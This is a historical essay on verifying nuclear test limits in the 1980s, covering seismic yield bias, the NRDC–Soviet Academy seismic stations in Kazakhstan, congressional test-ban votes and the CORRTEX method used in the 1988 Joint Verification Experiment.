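The two offers dealt with different problems. During a complete halt, any explosion the other side identified would be a breach, and its exact size would hardly matter. Measuring yields is useful only if testing continues under a limit. The invitation therefore suited a government that meant to keep testing, while the moratorium suited one that had decided to stop, at least for a while. Soviet scientists would also have learned about American yields from the Nevada visit, but Washington's main complaint was about Soviet yields, so the visit would have helped with that complaint only if Moscow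 had made a similar invitation in return.

Reagan tried again on 14 March 1986. He sent Gorbachev a description of CORRTEX, a method for measuring yield at the test site, and invited Soviet scientists to see it used in April (Reagan Library, 1986). He said he would move forward on ratifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty if the two sides could agree on a verification system that included CORRTEX. Two weeks later, after Gorbachev had called on television for a summit about a test ban, the White House replied that its view of a moratorium had not changed. It described "a moderate level of nuclear testing" as necessary for as long as the United States needed nuclear weapons to deter aggression (Reagan Library, 1986). In July the two governments agreed to begin talks between experts without preconditions (Djerejian, 1986, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian*).

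### How a legal test could look illegal

Reagan's March statement also accused the Soviet Union of "likely violations" of the 150-kiloton limit. If the charge was true, it was a strong reason to distrust a Soviet promise to stop testing. It rested on estimates made with the equation introduced earlier, M = A + B log q + bias correction. If American seismologists applied their Nevada values of A and B to a Soviet test and left out the correction for the rock, the estimated yield would be:

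estimated yield = true yield × 10^(bias ÷ B)

LONGSHOT, a 1965 test in Alaska, shows roughly how large the error could be. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300, which is 3.75 times too high. If the rock at a Soviet site had the same effect, the formula would put a test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons at about 560, and every test above 40 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit.

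The US Air Force ran the network that monitored Soviet tests. When the two governments began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the Air Force reported several Soviet tests well above it. President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, according to van der Vink and Paine. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

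Applying only half the correction still leaves a large error. Because the correction is applied to a logarithm, halving it reduces the overestimate from a factor of 3.75 to its square root, about 1.94. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then be estimated at about 290, and any test above about 77 kilotons would look illegal. These figures only illustrate the effect, since the true correction for Kazakhstan need not equal the Alaskan one. The panel's caution made sense for an intelligence service that feared missing a violation more than raising a false alarm, but an estimate biased towards finding violations is poor evidence that they happened.

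Even with the right correction, repeated measurements vary. In the 1970s American officials rated their method as accurate to within a factor of two. For a true yield of 150 kilotons, that means 95 percent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and slightly more than half between 118 and 190. If a country tests several times at the limit, about half the estimates will be above it by chance.

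The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had best yield estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. All the estimates for both countries were within the range expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American warheads and had little interest in a test ban, was among the first to do statistical studies of this kind.

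Defence Department witnesses drew a more alarming conclusion from the factor of two. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the testing talks, told Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. That was possible, but a country could not plan on it, because a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being measured at 600 or above. A smaller breach is easier to miss. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has roughly one chance in five of being measured at 150 or less, but the chance of five such tests all being measured that low is only about four in 10,000.

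Seismologists could also have narrowed the range by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is:

F = K^(1/√n)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. This reduces only the random error, so any error in the correction for the rock would remain. Removing that error required recording explosions of known yield at the Soviet site, but the two governments had put off exchanging such data until after ratification.

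The administration maintained its charge for some years. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, told a House committee that the evidence of likely violations had grown stronger. When a member asked for the reasoning, Burns answered that the United States thought violations were likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating the inability to verify compliance as evidence of violations. In 1990 the Bush administration changed the wording to say that past evidence had suggested violations.

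Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told the Senate intelligence committee that the charge was false. Thomas Cochran ran the NRDC's seismic project and wanted a test ban, so his word alone would not settle the matter, but the office that advised Congress had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier. Its analysis makes a deliberate programme of large tests very unlikely, though it does not rule out an occasional test slightly over the limit, which the treaty's allowance for accidents would have covered.

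### What counts as adequate

The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two. They reasoned that they would notice any sustained series of oversized tests, and that a single one would gain the Soviet Union little. Officials under Reagan called the measurements inadequate, although they were no worse than before and seismologists knew how to improve them. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the American government's attitude to limits on testing had changed. In their account, people who wanted to continue testing set a standard of verification that would prevent further limits. They add that the agencies responsible for judging whether the United States could verify a treaty themselves opposed more restrictions.

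The political scientist Nancy Gallagher made a related case in her 1999 book, also called *The Politics of Verification*. She argued that disputes about how much verification is enough are largely disputes about whether cooperation with the rival is worth having. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly concluded that nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without weighing its benefits against the risk and importance of undetected cheating.

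Van der Vink and Paine's best evidence is that Washington turned down chances to improve its own measurements. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, American negotiators proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then their troops had entered Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new technology export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government stations inside the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory. The invasion of Afghanistan is a reasonable excuse for the first refusal but doesn't explain the second.

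Frank Gaffney, a former senior Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw the limits of CORRTEX as an advantage. The method works only at a test that the other side has announced, so it is useless for policing a complete ban. The more time negotiators spent on it, he wrote, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for such a ban. Gaffney was describing his colleagues' thinking and may have overstated how deliberate it was. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same thing that year.

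Paine worked for the NRDC and had campaigned against the policy he was describing. The administration's defenders had a serious reply, which was that the standard could fairly rise because the weapons had changed. Barker told the Senate that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads with yields around 500 kilotons, much smaller than those of 1974. An illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons would therefore be more useful than before. The Soviet record on other agreements also gave grounds for suspicion. Moscow was secretly breaking the ban on biological weapons, and its new radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, as Soviet leaders later admitted. Having caught Moscow cheating on one agreement, Washington could reasonably ask for stronger proof on another.

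Political aims also influenced supporters of a test ban. Carter wanted a complete ban, so he withdrew the Threshold Test Ban Treaty from the Senate. His supporters feared that opponents would attach conditions to ratification that would make a complete ban impossible. The withdrawal also postponed the exchange of test data that would have corrected the American estimates. People who wanted a test ban were generally willing to accept more uncertainty to get one, and that judgement, like Reagan's, was political rather than scientific.

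The defenders' reply is a better argument for strict verification than for refusing to discuss a ban. If doubts about cheating had been the main obstacle, the administration would have had strong reason to want instruments in Kazakhstan as soon as possible.

### The moratorium that drew an answer

Gorbachev announced another one-year test halt on 5 October 1991, as part of his reply to Bush's withdrawal of short-range weapons. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, Russian President Boris Yeltsin kept the halt in place. France had been one of the firmest opponents of a test ban, but it joined the moratorium on 8 April 1992 and urged the United States to follow.

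Washington's response came from Congress. The House of Representatives had voted to restrict testing in August 1986, without success. By July 1992 Bush was trying to head off a stronger measure, and he promised no more than six tests a year, all for the safety and reliability of existing weapons. In September Congress went further and stopped American testing until 1 July 1993. The law then allowed at most 15 tests, mostly to improve safety, and banned all testing after 31 December 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Russia's defence minister responded in October that Russia would not resume testing before the middle of 1993.

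On paper, the 1991 halt was no better an offer than the one of 1985. It offered a shorter pause than the earlier halt had turned out to be, and Moscow could still end it at will. In February 1992 Yeltsin quietly ordered preparations for two to four tests in case the moratorium ended. American officials, recalling 1961, had complained about this kind of preparation. The halt also required less sacrifice, because the last Soviet test had been in October 1990 and Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991 after a popular campaign. If the size of the sacrifice decided the reply, the moratorium of 1985–87 should have been received better.

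Verification had improved in the meantime. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was in force, and American universities were helping to run seismic stations across the former Soviet Union. This removed one of the administration's arguments against a ban and must have made it easier for doubtful members of Congress to vote for one. But Reagan's 1982 directive had objected to a ban even if the Soviet Union complied, so better verification alone would not have been enough.

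The larger change was in how Americans saw the rival and their own need for new weapons. In 1985 the Reagan administration believed it was behind in an arms race with a hostile superpower. By 1992 that superpower no longer existed, and Iraq's secret nuclear programme had made the spread of weapons to other countries a more pressing worry, one that a test ban could somewhat reduce. In terms of the inequality, many members of Congress now saw a larger gain from stopping and a smaller loss if Russia cheated.

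This supports the view that the receiver's politics decides, but Americans had changed their beliefs partly because of what Moscow had done since 1985, including accepting inspectors, withdrawing from Eastern Europe and agreeing to large cuts in its forces. The executive branch had changed its mind much less than Congress, and Bush still wanted to test in 1992. American testing stopped because Congress put the halt into a spending bill, which he signed despite objecting to the limits on testing.

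## What the American seismic stations near Semipalatinsk proved

The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing of 1985–87, but in July 1986 American seismologists began recording near the main Soviet test site under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The project tested whether people outside government can make a one-sided offer verifiable when their own government will not take it up.

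### The agreement of 28 May 1986

The physicist Thomas Cochran spent his first decade at the NRDC fighting a plutonium-fuelled reactor. In the 1980s he began compiling public data on American nuclear weapons and tried to work out how many tests the US government had kept secret. As he recalled in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he realised that seismometers outside the Nevada test site could detect small tests. He doubted that anyone would fund monitoring of the United States alone, so a colleague suggested doing the same in the Soviet Union.

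In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters asking Reagan and Gorbachev to let private scientists set up stations near each test site. Over lunch, he showed them to Vitaly Churkin, a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium. According to Cochran, that demand killed the idea.

Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy who advised the Communist Party leadership on weapons technology, had already been considering something similar. In October 1985 he told the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group place seismometers around Semipalatinsk, according to *An appreciation*, a posthumous tribute to Velikhov by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025). The two men organised a workshop in Moscow the following May. Velikhov came to it almost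 directly from Chernobyl, where he had received a large dose of radiation while advising on the damaged reactor.

Cochran presented his plan at the workshop. The Academy then sent the Americans to Leningrad for a couple of days while Velikhov looked for support. When they came back, Velikhov said he was meeting some Bulgarians that afternoon. He told the Americans to write an agreement with his staff and proposed to sign it at seven. Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, signed for the American side on 28 May.

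Cochran has given two accounts of how much authority Velikhov had. In a talk the following April, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), he said Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by the day of the signing. In 2026 he said Velikhov had signed without the permissions he needed and never got them. The surviving Soviet papers suggest that formal permission did come, but six weeks late.

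The agreement was mutual on paper, with three stations near Semipalatinsk and three near the Nevada test site. But it was a one-sided transparency offer because the Soviet side had promised to admit the Americans even if Washington kept Soviet scientists out, according to a report in *Science* cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*.

### The Central Committee's decision

The American team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment. Velikhov was in hospital, and officials told Cochran that his team did not have permission to go to the test site. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), which draws on the papers of a Central Committee official, reports that the Soviet military strongly opposed the project.

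Cochran and the Soviet geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok got around the objection by preparing a memorandum, which Velikhov and Cochran signed, agreeing that the research could succeed without recording any nuclear weapons tests. Hoffman explains that in practice the Americans would have to turn off their instruments if the Soviet Union resumed testing.

The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved the work on 9 July, the day the Americans began setting up their first station. In its resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the committee put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the agreement. It also told the party's propaganda department to promote "the Soviet Union's new move". *Pravda* was to interview Velikhov, and Soviet television was to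 show a recording station and talk to the American scientists.

Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, who helped lead the American field team, told the Los Angeles Times in June that he strongly suspected the Soviets had reasons "other than just scientific", but that he could still do valuable experiments. He also wanted to keep his distance from the NRDC's politics. By the end of July he was less worried, according to the paper's *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*, although Gorbachev had by then sent the team a message of congratulations.

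The publicity may have protected the project. Once Soviet viewers had seen American scientists at work in Kazakhstan, the military would have found it harder to have them sent home.

### Stations, sensors and crews

The three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, formed a triangle around the test site, each roughly 200 kilometres from it. The Americans chose the locations but could not enter the military range, according to a Russian history of the project by Амрамина and Пилипенко (2018), *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*. By the end of August 1986 all three were recording with portable instruments on the surface, most on loan from Scripps.

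Soviet crews drilled a hole 70 to 100 metres deep into the granite at each station to hold better instruments. Wind and other surface disturbances shake the ground less at that depth, so sensors can pick up weaker signals. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that sensors in these boreholes would detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site. NRDC put the project's first-year cost at $2.4 million. Private foundations paid for most of the American share, and Cochran remembered leaving one meeting of funders in New York with half a million dollars from each of three foundations.

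Pairs of American seismologists took turns working at the stations alongside colleagues from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth. The joint crews protected both sides, because Soviet staff could see what the foreign equipment was recording and the Americans could see whether anyone had tampered with it.

The borehole sensors recorded unusually high frequencies, up to 100 cycles per second. Setting off a bomb in a large cavity muffles the low frequencies most, so the high ones offer a better chance of detecting the explosion, provided they are still strong enough to measure when they reach the station. On 21 July 1986, the surface instruments at Karkaralinsk recorded an earthquake 626 kilometres away. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports a clear signal from it up to at least 30 cycles per second, the highest frequency the recorder's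 filter let through. This was an encouraging sign that rock near Kazakhstan's test site transmits high frequencies well, though one earthquake could not show that the same was true across the rest of the Soviet Union.

Four days earlier the station had recorded an American nuclear test in Nevada, and the recording was useful in the dispute over Soviet yields. A seismic wave weakens by the same proportion in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, so the stations could measure how well the local rock transmits waves without waiting for a Soviet test. The American tests, which Gorbachev wanted to stop, supplied some of the best data.

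Cochran also described a less accurate method, which compares recordings of the same distant earthquake from stations near both test sites:

bias ≈ M(Kazakhstan) − M(Nevada)

Each M is the earthquake's magnitude as estimated near that test site, after allowing for distance. If the waves arrive twice as strong in Kazakhstan as in Nevada, the two magnitudes differ by the logarithm of 2, or about 0.3. If B in the yield equation is 0.8, an illustrative value, a seismologist who ignored this difference would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of about 2.4. The joint team found that explosions at Semipalatinsk should produce waves more than twice as strong as equal explosions in Nevada, according to Amramina and Pilipenko.

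### The three explosions of September 1987

In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons in Kazakhstan, one on the test site and two outside the triangle of stations. According to *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1989), the explosions were meant to show how sensitive the stations were, measure how efficiently high-frequency waves travelled, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes.

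The stations recorded all three explosions clearly. One recording, reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary*, shows a 10-ton explosion from 255 kilometres away. The explosion is easy to see even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time. This accidentally tested one way to cheat, which is to set off a bomb during an earthquake. It was a fairly easy test, because waves from such a distant earthquake have lost most of their high frequencies. A large earthquake nearby would hide an explosion better, but a cheater could wait a long time for one.

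The smallest charge the stations had detected, ten tons, was 1/15,000 of the 150 kilotons that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed. The result is more relevant to muffled tests than to ordinary ones. If a cavity weakens the signal by a factor of 70, a 1-kiloton bomb looks like an explosion of about 14 tons, so the stations would probably have recorded a muffled test of that size at Semipalatinsk. The experiment did not directly confirm the NRDC's prediction of "a few tons", since nobody fired a charge that small.

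Soviet seismologists also developed a method for locating explosions to within 3 to 5 kilometres. An inspection team would have had to search roughly 30 to 80 square kilometres, which is difficult but not hopeless.

Detecting an explosion's seismic waves is easier than telling them apart from an earthquake's. Two minutes before one scheduled blast, the recorder began to move, and many of the people present thought the charge had gone off early. H. Eissler, a seismologist from San Diego, saw at once that it was a distant earthquake, probably in the western Pacific. The explosion came on time, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later. But everyone there knew in advance when and where the explosion would happen and how large it would be, which a monitoring network would not know about a secret test.

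The Office of Technology Assessment warned that ordinary seismic methods could not always distinguish a small, secret nuclear test from a mining blast. More sensitive stations would also record more quarry blasts, and somebody would have to explain each suspicious one.

### What three stations could not rule out

A government that knows where the seismometers are can test somewhere else. The recording of the 10-ton explosion showed that a blast that small could be detected 255 kilometres away. Three circles of that radius would cover less than 3 percent of the Soviet Union, even if they didn't overlap. The stations could detect larger explosions farther away, and stations in Norway already covered the other main Soviet test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. But a small, muffled test in a salt cavern thousands of kilometres from Kazakhstan could easily have gone undetected by all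 of them.

Cochran acknowledged this. In 1987 he cited an estimate that 25 stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 elsewhere could verify a limit of 1 kiloton, even if the tester muffled the explosion in a cavity. Charles Archambeau, one of the estimate's authors, was the NRDC's chief seismic adviser and had an interest in the method. The first data from Kazakhstan were consistent with his assumptions that sites would be quiet and that high-frequency waves would travel efficiently. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismologists still disagreed about how far results from one region applied to the whole country, and it expected the disagreement to last until there were data from many more places.

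The stations also covered only part of the moratorium. They began recording in July 1986, eleven months after it started. The NRDC had planned to add more sensitive borehole instruments in January 1987, but in April Cochran said that the teams had been installing and calibrating them over the previous two months. The Soviet Union had resumed testing on 26 February, so these instruments recorded little or none of the moratorium they were meant to help verify.

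Once testing resumed, the Soviet government enforced the condition it had set in July 1986. A military official flew to each station a few days before a test, and the crew shut down and sealed the instruments. The official was supposed to return the day after the test so the crew could restart the instruments, but reaching the remote stations often took longer. In the first two months the stations were off about half the time.

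Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little damage, because the project was meant to show that seismologists could confirm the absence of secret tests. The shutdowns also gave the NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before. His argument is reasonable for a complete ban, under which a request to switch off the seismometers would itself be a warning. But for a limit on the size of tests, the shutdowns were a serious flaw, because they removed the recordings that inspectors would most want.

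### The event of 1 August 1986

Three weeks after the first station opened, seismometers picked up a disturbance near the test sites on Novaya Zemlya. Earthquakes are rare there, and the Soviet Union was supposed to be observing its moratorium, so the signal caused some concern. Recordings from the surrounding region did not show whether it was an explosion. According to Smith's summary in *Geosciences*, the British seismologists Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall used recordings from more distant stations to show in September 1989 that it had been an earthquake.

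The Kazakh stations were more than 2,500 kilometres away and could not have replaced instruments on the islands. But the more distant recordings proved decisive in this case, probably because the differences between earthquakes and explosions are sometimes clearer from far away. This complicates the argument that monitoring simply needs more sensors close to the test sites. The British analysis took three years to appear, which would be far too slow for a government deciding whether to resume its own tests.

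The same thing happened eleven years later. In August 1997 American newspapers reported that Washington suspected Russia of a nuclear test. In *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (1997), the seismologist Lynn Sykes explained that the signal came from a small earthquake. Seismologists had much better networks by then, but suspicion persisted, partly because a sensitive network picks up more small events, and a government that already distrusts its rival may read one of them as cheating.

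### What the stations revealed about Soviet intentions

Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed Soviet scientists who had taken part, and found that most of the stations' results confirmed or refined what seismologists in both countries already believed. They concluded that the main achievement was to show politicians and the public what seismology could do. Soviet readers had few other ways to find out. At the time, Soviet censors were cutting articles about alleged treaty violations out of Western journals, including articles that defended the Soviet Union.

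The project's evidence about Soviet intentions was more novel, but limited. At the end of 1962, Khrushchev had offered to allow two or three inspections a year, but he withdrew the offer the following summer. Gorbachev now let Americans live beside their instruments in a closed region, despite objections from his military and, according to von Hippel and colleagues, strong opposition in the Politburo. This was good evidence that Moscow no longer regarded every foreign seismometer as a tool for spying, and would probably accept some monitoring on Soviet territory as part of a treaty.

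The offer to host the stations was much weaker evidence that Gorbachev would give up testing for good, because a government that meant to cheat could have made the same offer without giving up much. Seismometers in Norway could already pick up small explosions at Semipalatinsk, so even without the new stations, a cheating government would have had to muffle its tests there or keep them very small. The new stations made such tests somewhat harder to hide. A cheating government could still have moved its tests elsewhere, and any Soviet government could turn the stations off and resume testing openly, as happened within eight months.

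Moscow was still selective about what it showed. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a laser test site that the Pentagon said could attack satellites. Hoffman found that the Central Committee's staff objected because visitors would soon see how old the equipment was, and the Committee rejected the proposal. Seismometers 200 kilometres from a test site exposed no such weakness, which fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states accept monitoring more readily when it reveals little beyond whether they are complying.

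### Quiet help and open criticism in Washington

The NRDC was independent of the US government, but the government could have stopped the project. Before the May workshop, Cochran and DeWind briefed John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state. Whitehead sent DeWind a short letter reminding him of American policy. It did not tell him to stay at home, so he and Cochran took it as permission. The seismologists then needed an export licence to take their equipment to a communist country, and they got one in little more than a week.

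A State Department spokesman said in June that the agreement "appears encouraging", but that governments would have to settle verification questions themselves. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and a well-known opponent of arms control deals with Moscow, publicly criticised the project. The NRDC nevertheless reported in November that it had received quiet encouragement and help from inside the executive branch, and said it was interested in handing the whole project to the government.

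The administration preferred to work through official talks. On 14 August 1986 Reagan sent Congress a study, required by law, of how the two countries might develop verification together. In his covering letter (Reagan Library, 1986), he called nuclear testing the most promising field for such cooperation. He pointed to talks between government experts, who had just met in Geneva, and to improving verification of the existing treaties, but did not mention the Americans already recording in Kazakhstan.

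Velikhov told reporters in July that the project was non-governmental because the United States had not proposed joint action, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* (1986) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. This was somewhat unfair to Washington, since Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada, though the two governments wanted to cooperate on different things.

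### The visa dispute and the Nevada stations

In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose the three sites around the Nevada test site. The administration did not act on their visas until after their planned departure date. It then said they could visit the proposed sites, which were outside the government's test range, only if they first watched a nuclear explosion at the range and a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measures an explosion's yield with a buried cable.

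The condition served the administration's larger aim of getting Moscow to accept CORRTEX. The Soviets held that CORRTEX worked well for measuring one's own tests but poorly for checking a rival's, because the results depended on what the rival said about the rock and the placement of the bomb. If that information was unreliable, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Moscow also did not want to renegotiate a treaty both countries had already signed.

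Igor Nersesov, who led the Soviet field team, gave a simpler reason for declining. "We are seismologists, not nuclear specialists," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*. The visitors could stay only seven days. The Americans took them to La Jolla, California, where the two teams picked the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

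Early in 1987 the NRDC invited three Soviet seismologists to spend two months helping build the stations, and the administration imposed the same restrictions. Velikhov tried to break the impasse with a workshop in Moscow on measuring yields, where Soviet experts presented papers on CORRTEX. He invited specialists from the American weapons laboratories, but they did not come.

Cochran said it was appalling that American scientists were freer to travel and do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists were in the United States. He had a point about this project, although the Americans could not enter the Soviet test range and had to seal their instruments on request. He also accused the administration of using the seismologists for propaganda. The condition made little technical sense, since the Soviet visitors had no expertise in CORRTEX. But the Soviet government could have ended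 the dispute by letting them attend, and it refused. Both governments were putting their position on CORRTEX ahead of the seismologists' work.

The dispute delayed the Nevada stations but did not stop them. In February 1987, a team from the University of Nevada placed temporary instruments at the three sites, Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada and Deep Springs in California. By December, Soviet scientists were in Reno discussing data from both countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987). The permanent stations began operating in early 1988.

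That April the State Department let Soviet scientists work in the field in Nevada, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada* reported, in time for a series of chemical explosions of up to 15 tons. This was nearly two years after the Americans began work in Kazakhstan. Cochran told the Senate in 1990 that the U.S. government had also taken over paying for the American work in the Soviet Union in 1988, when the teams began moving the Kazakh stations to other parts of the country. The monitoring that outsiders had started grew into a larger network only with government money.

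### The House vote of 8 August 1986

The project had its quickest political effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986, less than a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop American tests above 1 kiloton. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726*, the halt would last a year and would apply only if the Soviet Union also stopped testing and met conditions for better verification. *Nuclear Test Ban*, by LCV, an environmental group that scores members' votes, gives the length as nine months. The difference may arise because the halt was to start on 1 January 1987 and the fiscal year ended nine months later.

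During the debate Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. The NRDC said the project had persuaded important moderates, including the measure's sponsor, Les Aspin, that Soviet attitudes to verification might be changing. The group had reason to claim credit, and its project was not the only influence. The House had already passed non-binding resolutions on testing, and LCV says members turned to a binding measure when Reagan did not respond to those resolutions.

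The timing suggests that access impressed the House more than any scientific result. In August 1986 the Americans had only portable instruments on the surface and a few weeks of recordings. The explosions that showed what the stations could detect were still a year away. But members could see that the Soviet Union had let American scientists in, which undercut the argument that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its soil. Their measure still required both countries to accept monitoring, so they were not taking Soviet compliance on trust.

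The vote did not change American policy. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. In May 1987, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, the House passed a similar proposal by 234 to 187, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. The same number voted in favour as before. The opposition grew by 32 votes, but 32 more members voted, so the totals don't show that the end of the moratorium much reduced support for the idea.

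## What turned Soviet openness into reciprocal verification

In July 1986 the Soviet Union hosted American seismologists, although the US government had promised nothing in return. Within four years the two governments had agreed to measure each other's nuclear tests at the test site, and each had inspectors living beside a missile plant in the other's country. These agreements followed the one-sided offers, but that does not show that the offers caused them.

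The first agreement, in September 1986, concerned armies. Thirty-five states meeting in Stockholm agreed to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance and to admit inspectors to check compliance. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. The Soviet Union had never before accepted compulsory inspection of its forces on its own soil. The Politburo overruled Marshal Akhromeyev's objections, and he then travelled to Stockholm to announce the change. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

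On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could return at short notice for years afterwards. Americans monitored the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah. The United States had earlier demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. When Moscow indicated in 1987 that it could accept this demand if it applied to both sides, Washington faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors at secret American sites and withdrew it.

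At the same summit, the two leaders agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests.

### How CORRTEX works

The American method for these measurements was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. A crew lowered an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that held the nuclear device. When the device exploded, a shock wave spread through the rock and crushed the cable, shortening it from the bottom up. A recorder on the surface sent pulses down the cable and timed their return. As the cable got shorter, the pulses returned sooner, which showed how far the shock wave had travelled.

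The larger the explosion, the faster the shock wave spreads. The appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) gives the formula that American analysts fitted to the data:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t ÷ W^(1/3))^0.475

Here R is the shock front's distance from the centre of the explosion in metres, t is the time since detonation in milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. The formula works only during a brief interval in which the type of rock makes little difference. For a 150-kiloton explosion, that interval runs from about 0.5 milliseconds to 2.6 milliseconds after detonation, when the shock front is between 11 and 24 metres from the centre.

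Solving the formula for W shows that the estimated yield rises with roughly the 5.7th power of the distance, so small surveying errors cause large errors in the estimate. An error of one metre in a true distance of 20 metres changes the estimate by about a third, or nearly 50 kilotons at the treaty limit. Van der Vink and Paine give the same figure for a device 700 metres underground.

Analysts also need to know the rock well enough to choose the right interval. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a wide interval gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A narrower one, chosen from experience with similar tests, gave an average of 60.

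The canister that holds the device can distort the shock wave too, so the visitors have to examine it and may need the host to limit its size. They might spend ten weeks at the test site. Their cables also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, which could reveal how the weapon works, so American engineers designed the recorder not to capture the pulse. A seismometer hundreds of kilometres away avoids these problems.

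The Reagan administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in a familiar kind of rock. It based this estimate on only four experiments in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued for the method on the grounds that distant seismometers could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough to verify the treaties. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismologists could do about as well as CORRTEX once they had calibrated their formula for the Soviet site. Van der Vink directed that study before he wrote with Paine, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

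### Two explosions, August and September 1988

The United States set off the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The White House said that day that the purpose was to help the two governments agree on how to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviet Union set off the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with American scientists at the site. Each government also gave the other the yields of five past tests.

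The Nevada results were awkward for Washington. Van der Vink and Paine recount a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. The two figures probably came from two cables, one in the separate hole and one in the hole with the device. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, but ran the story under a headline about an American "violation". The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit.

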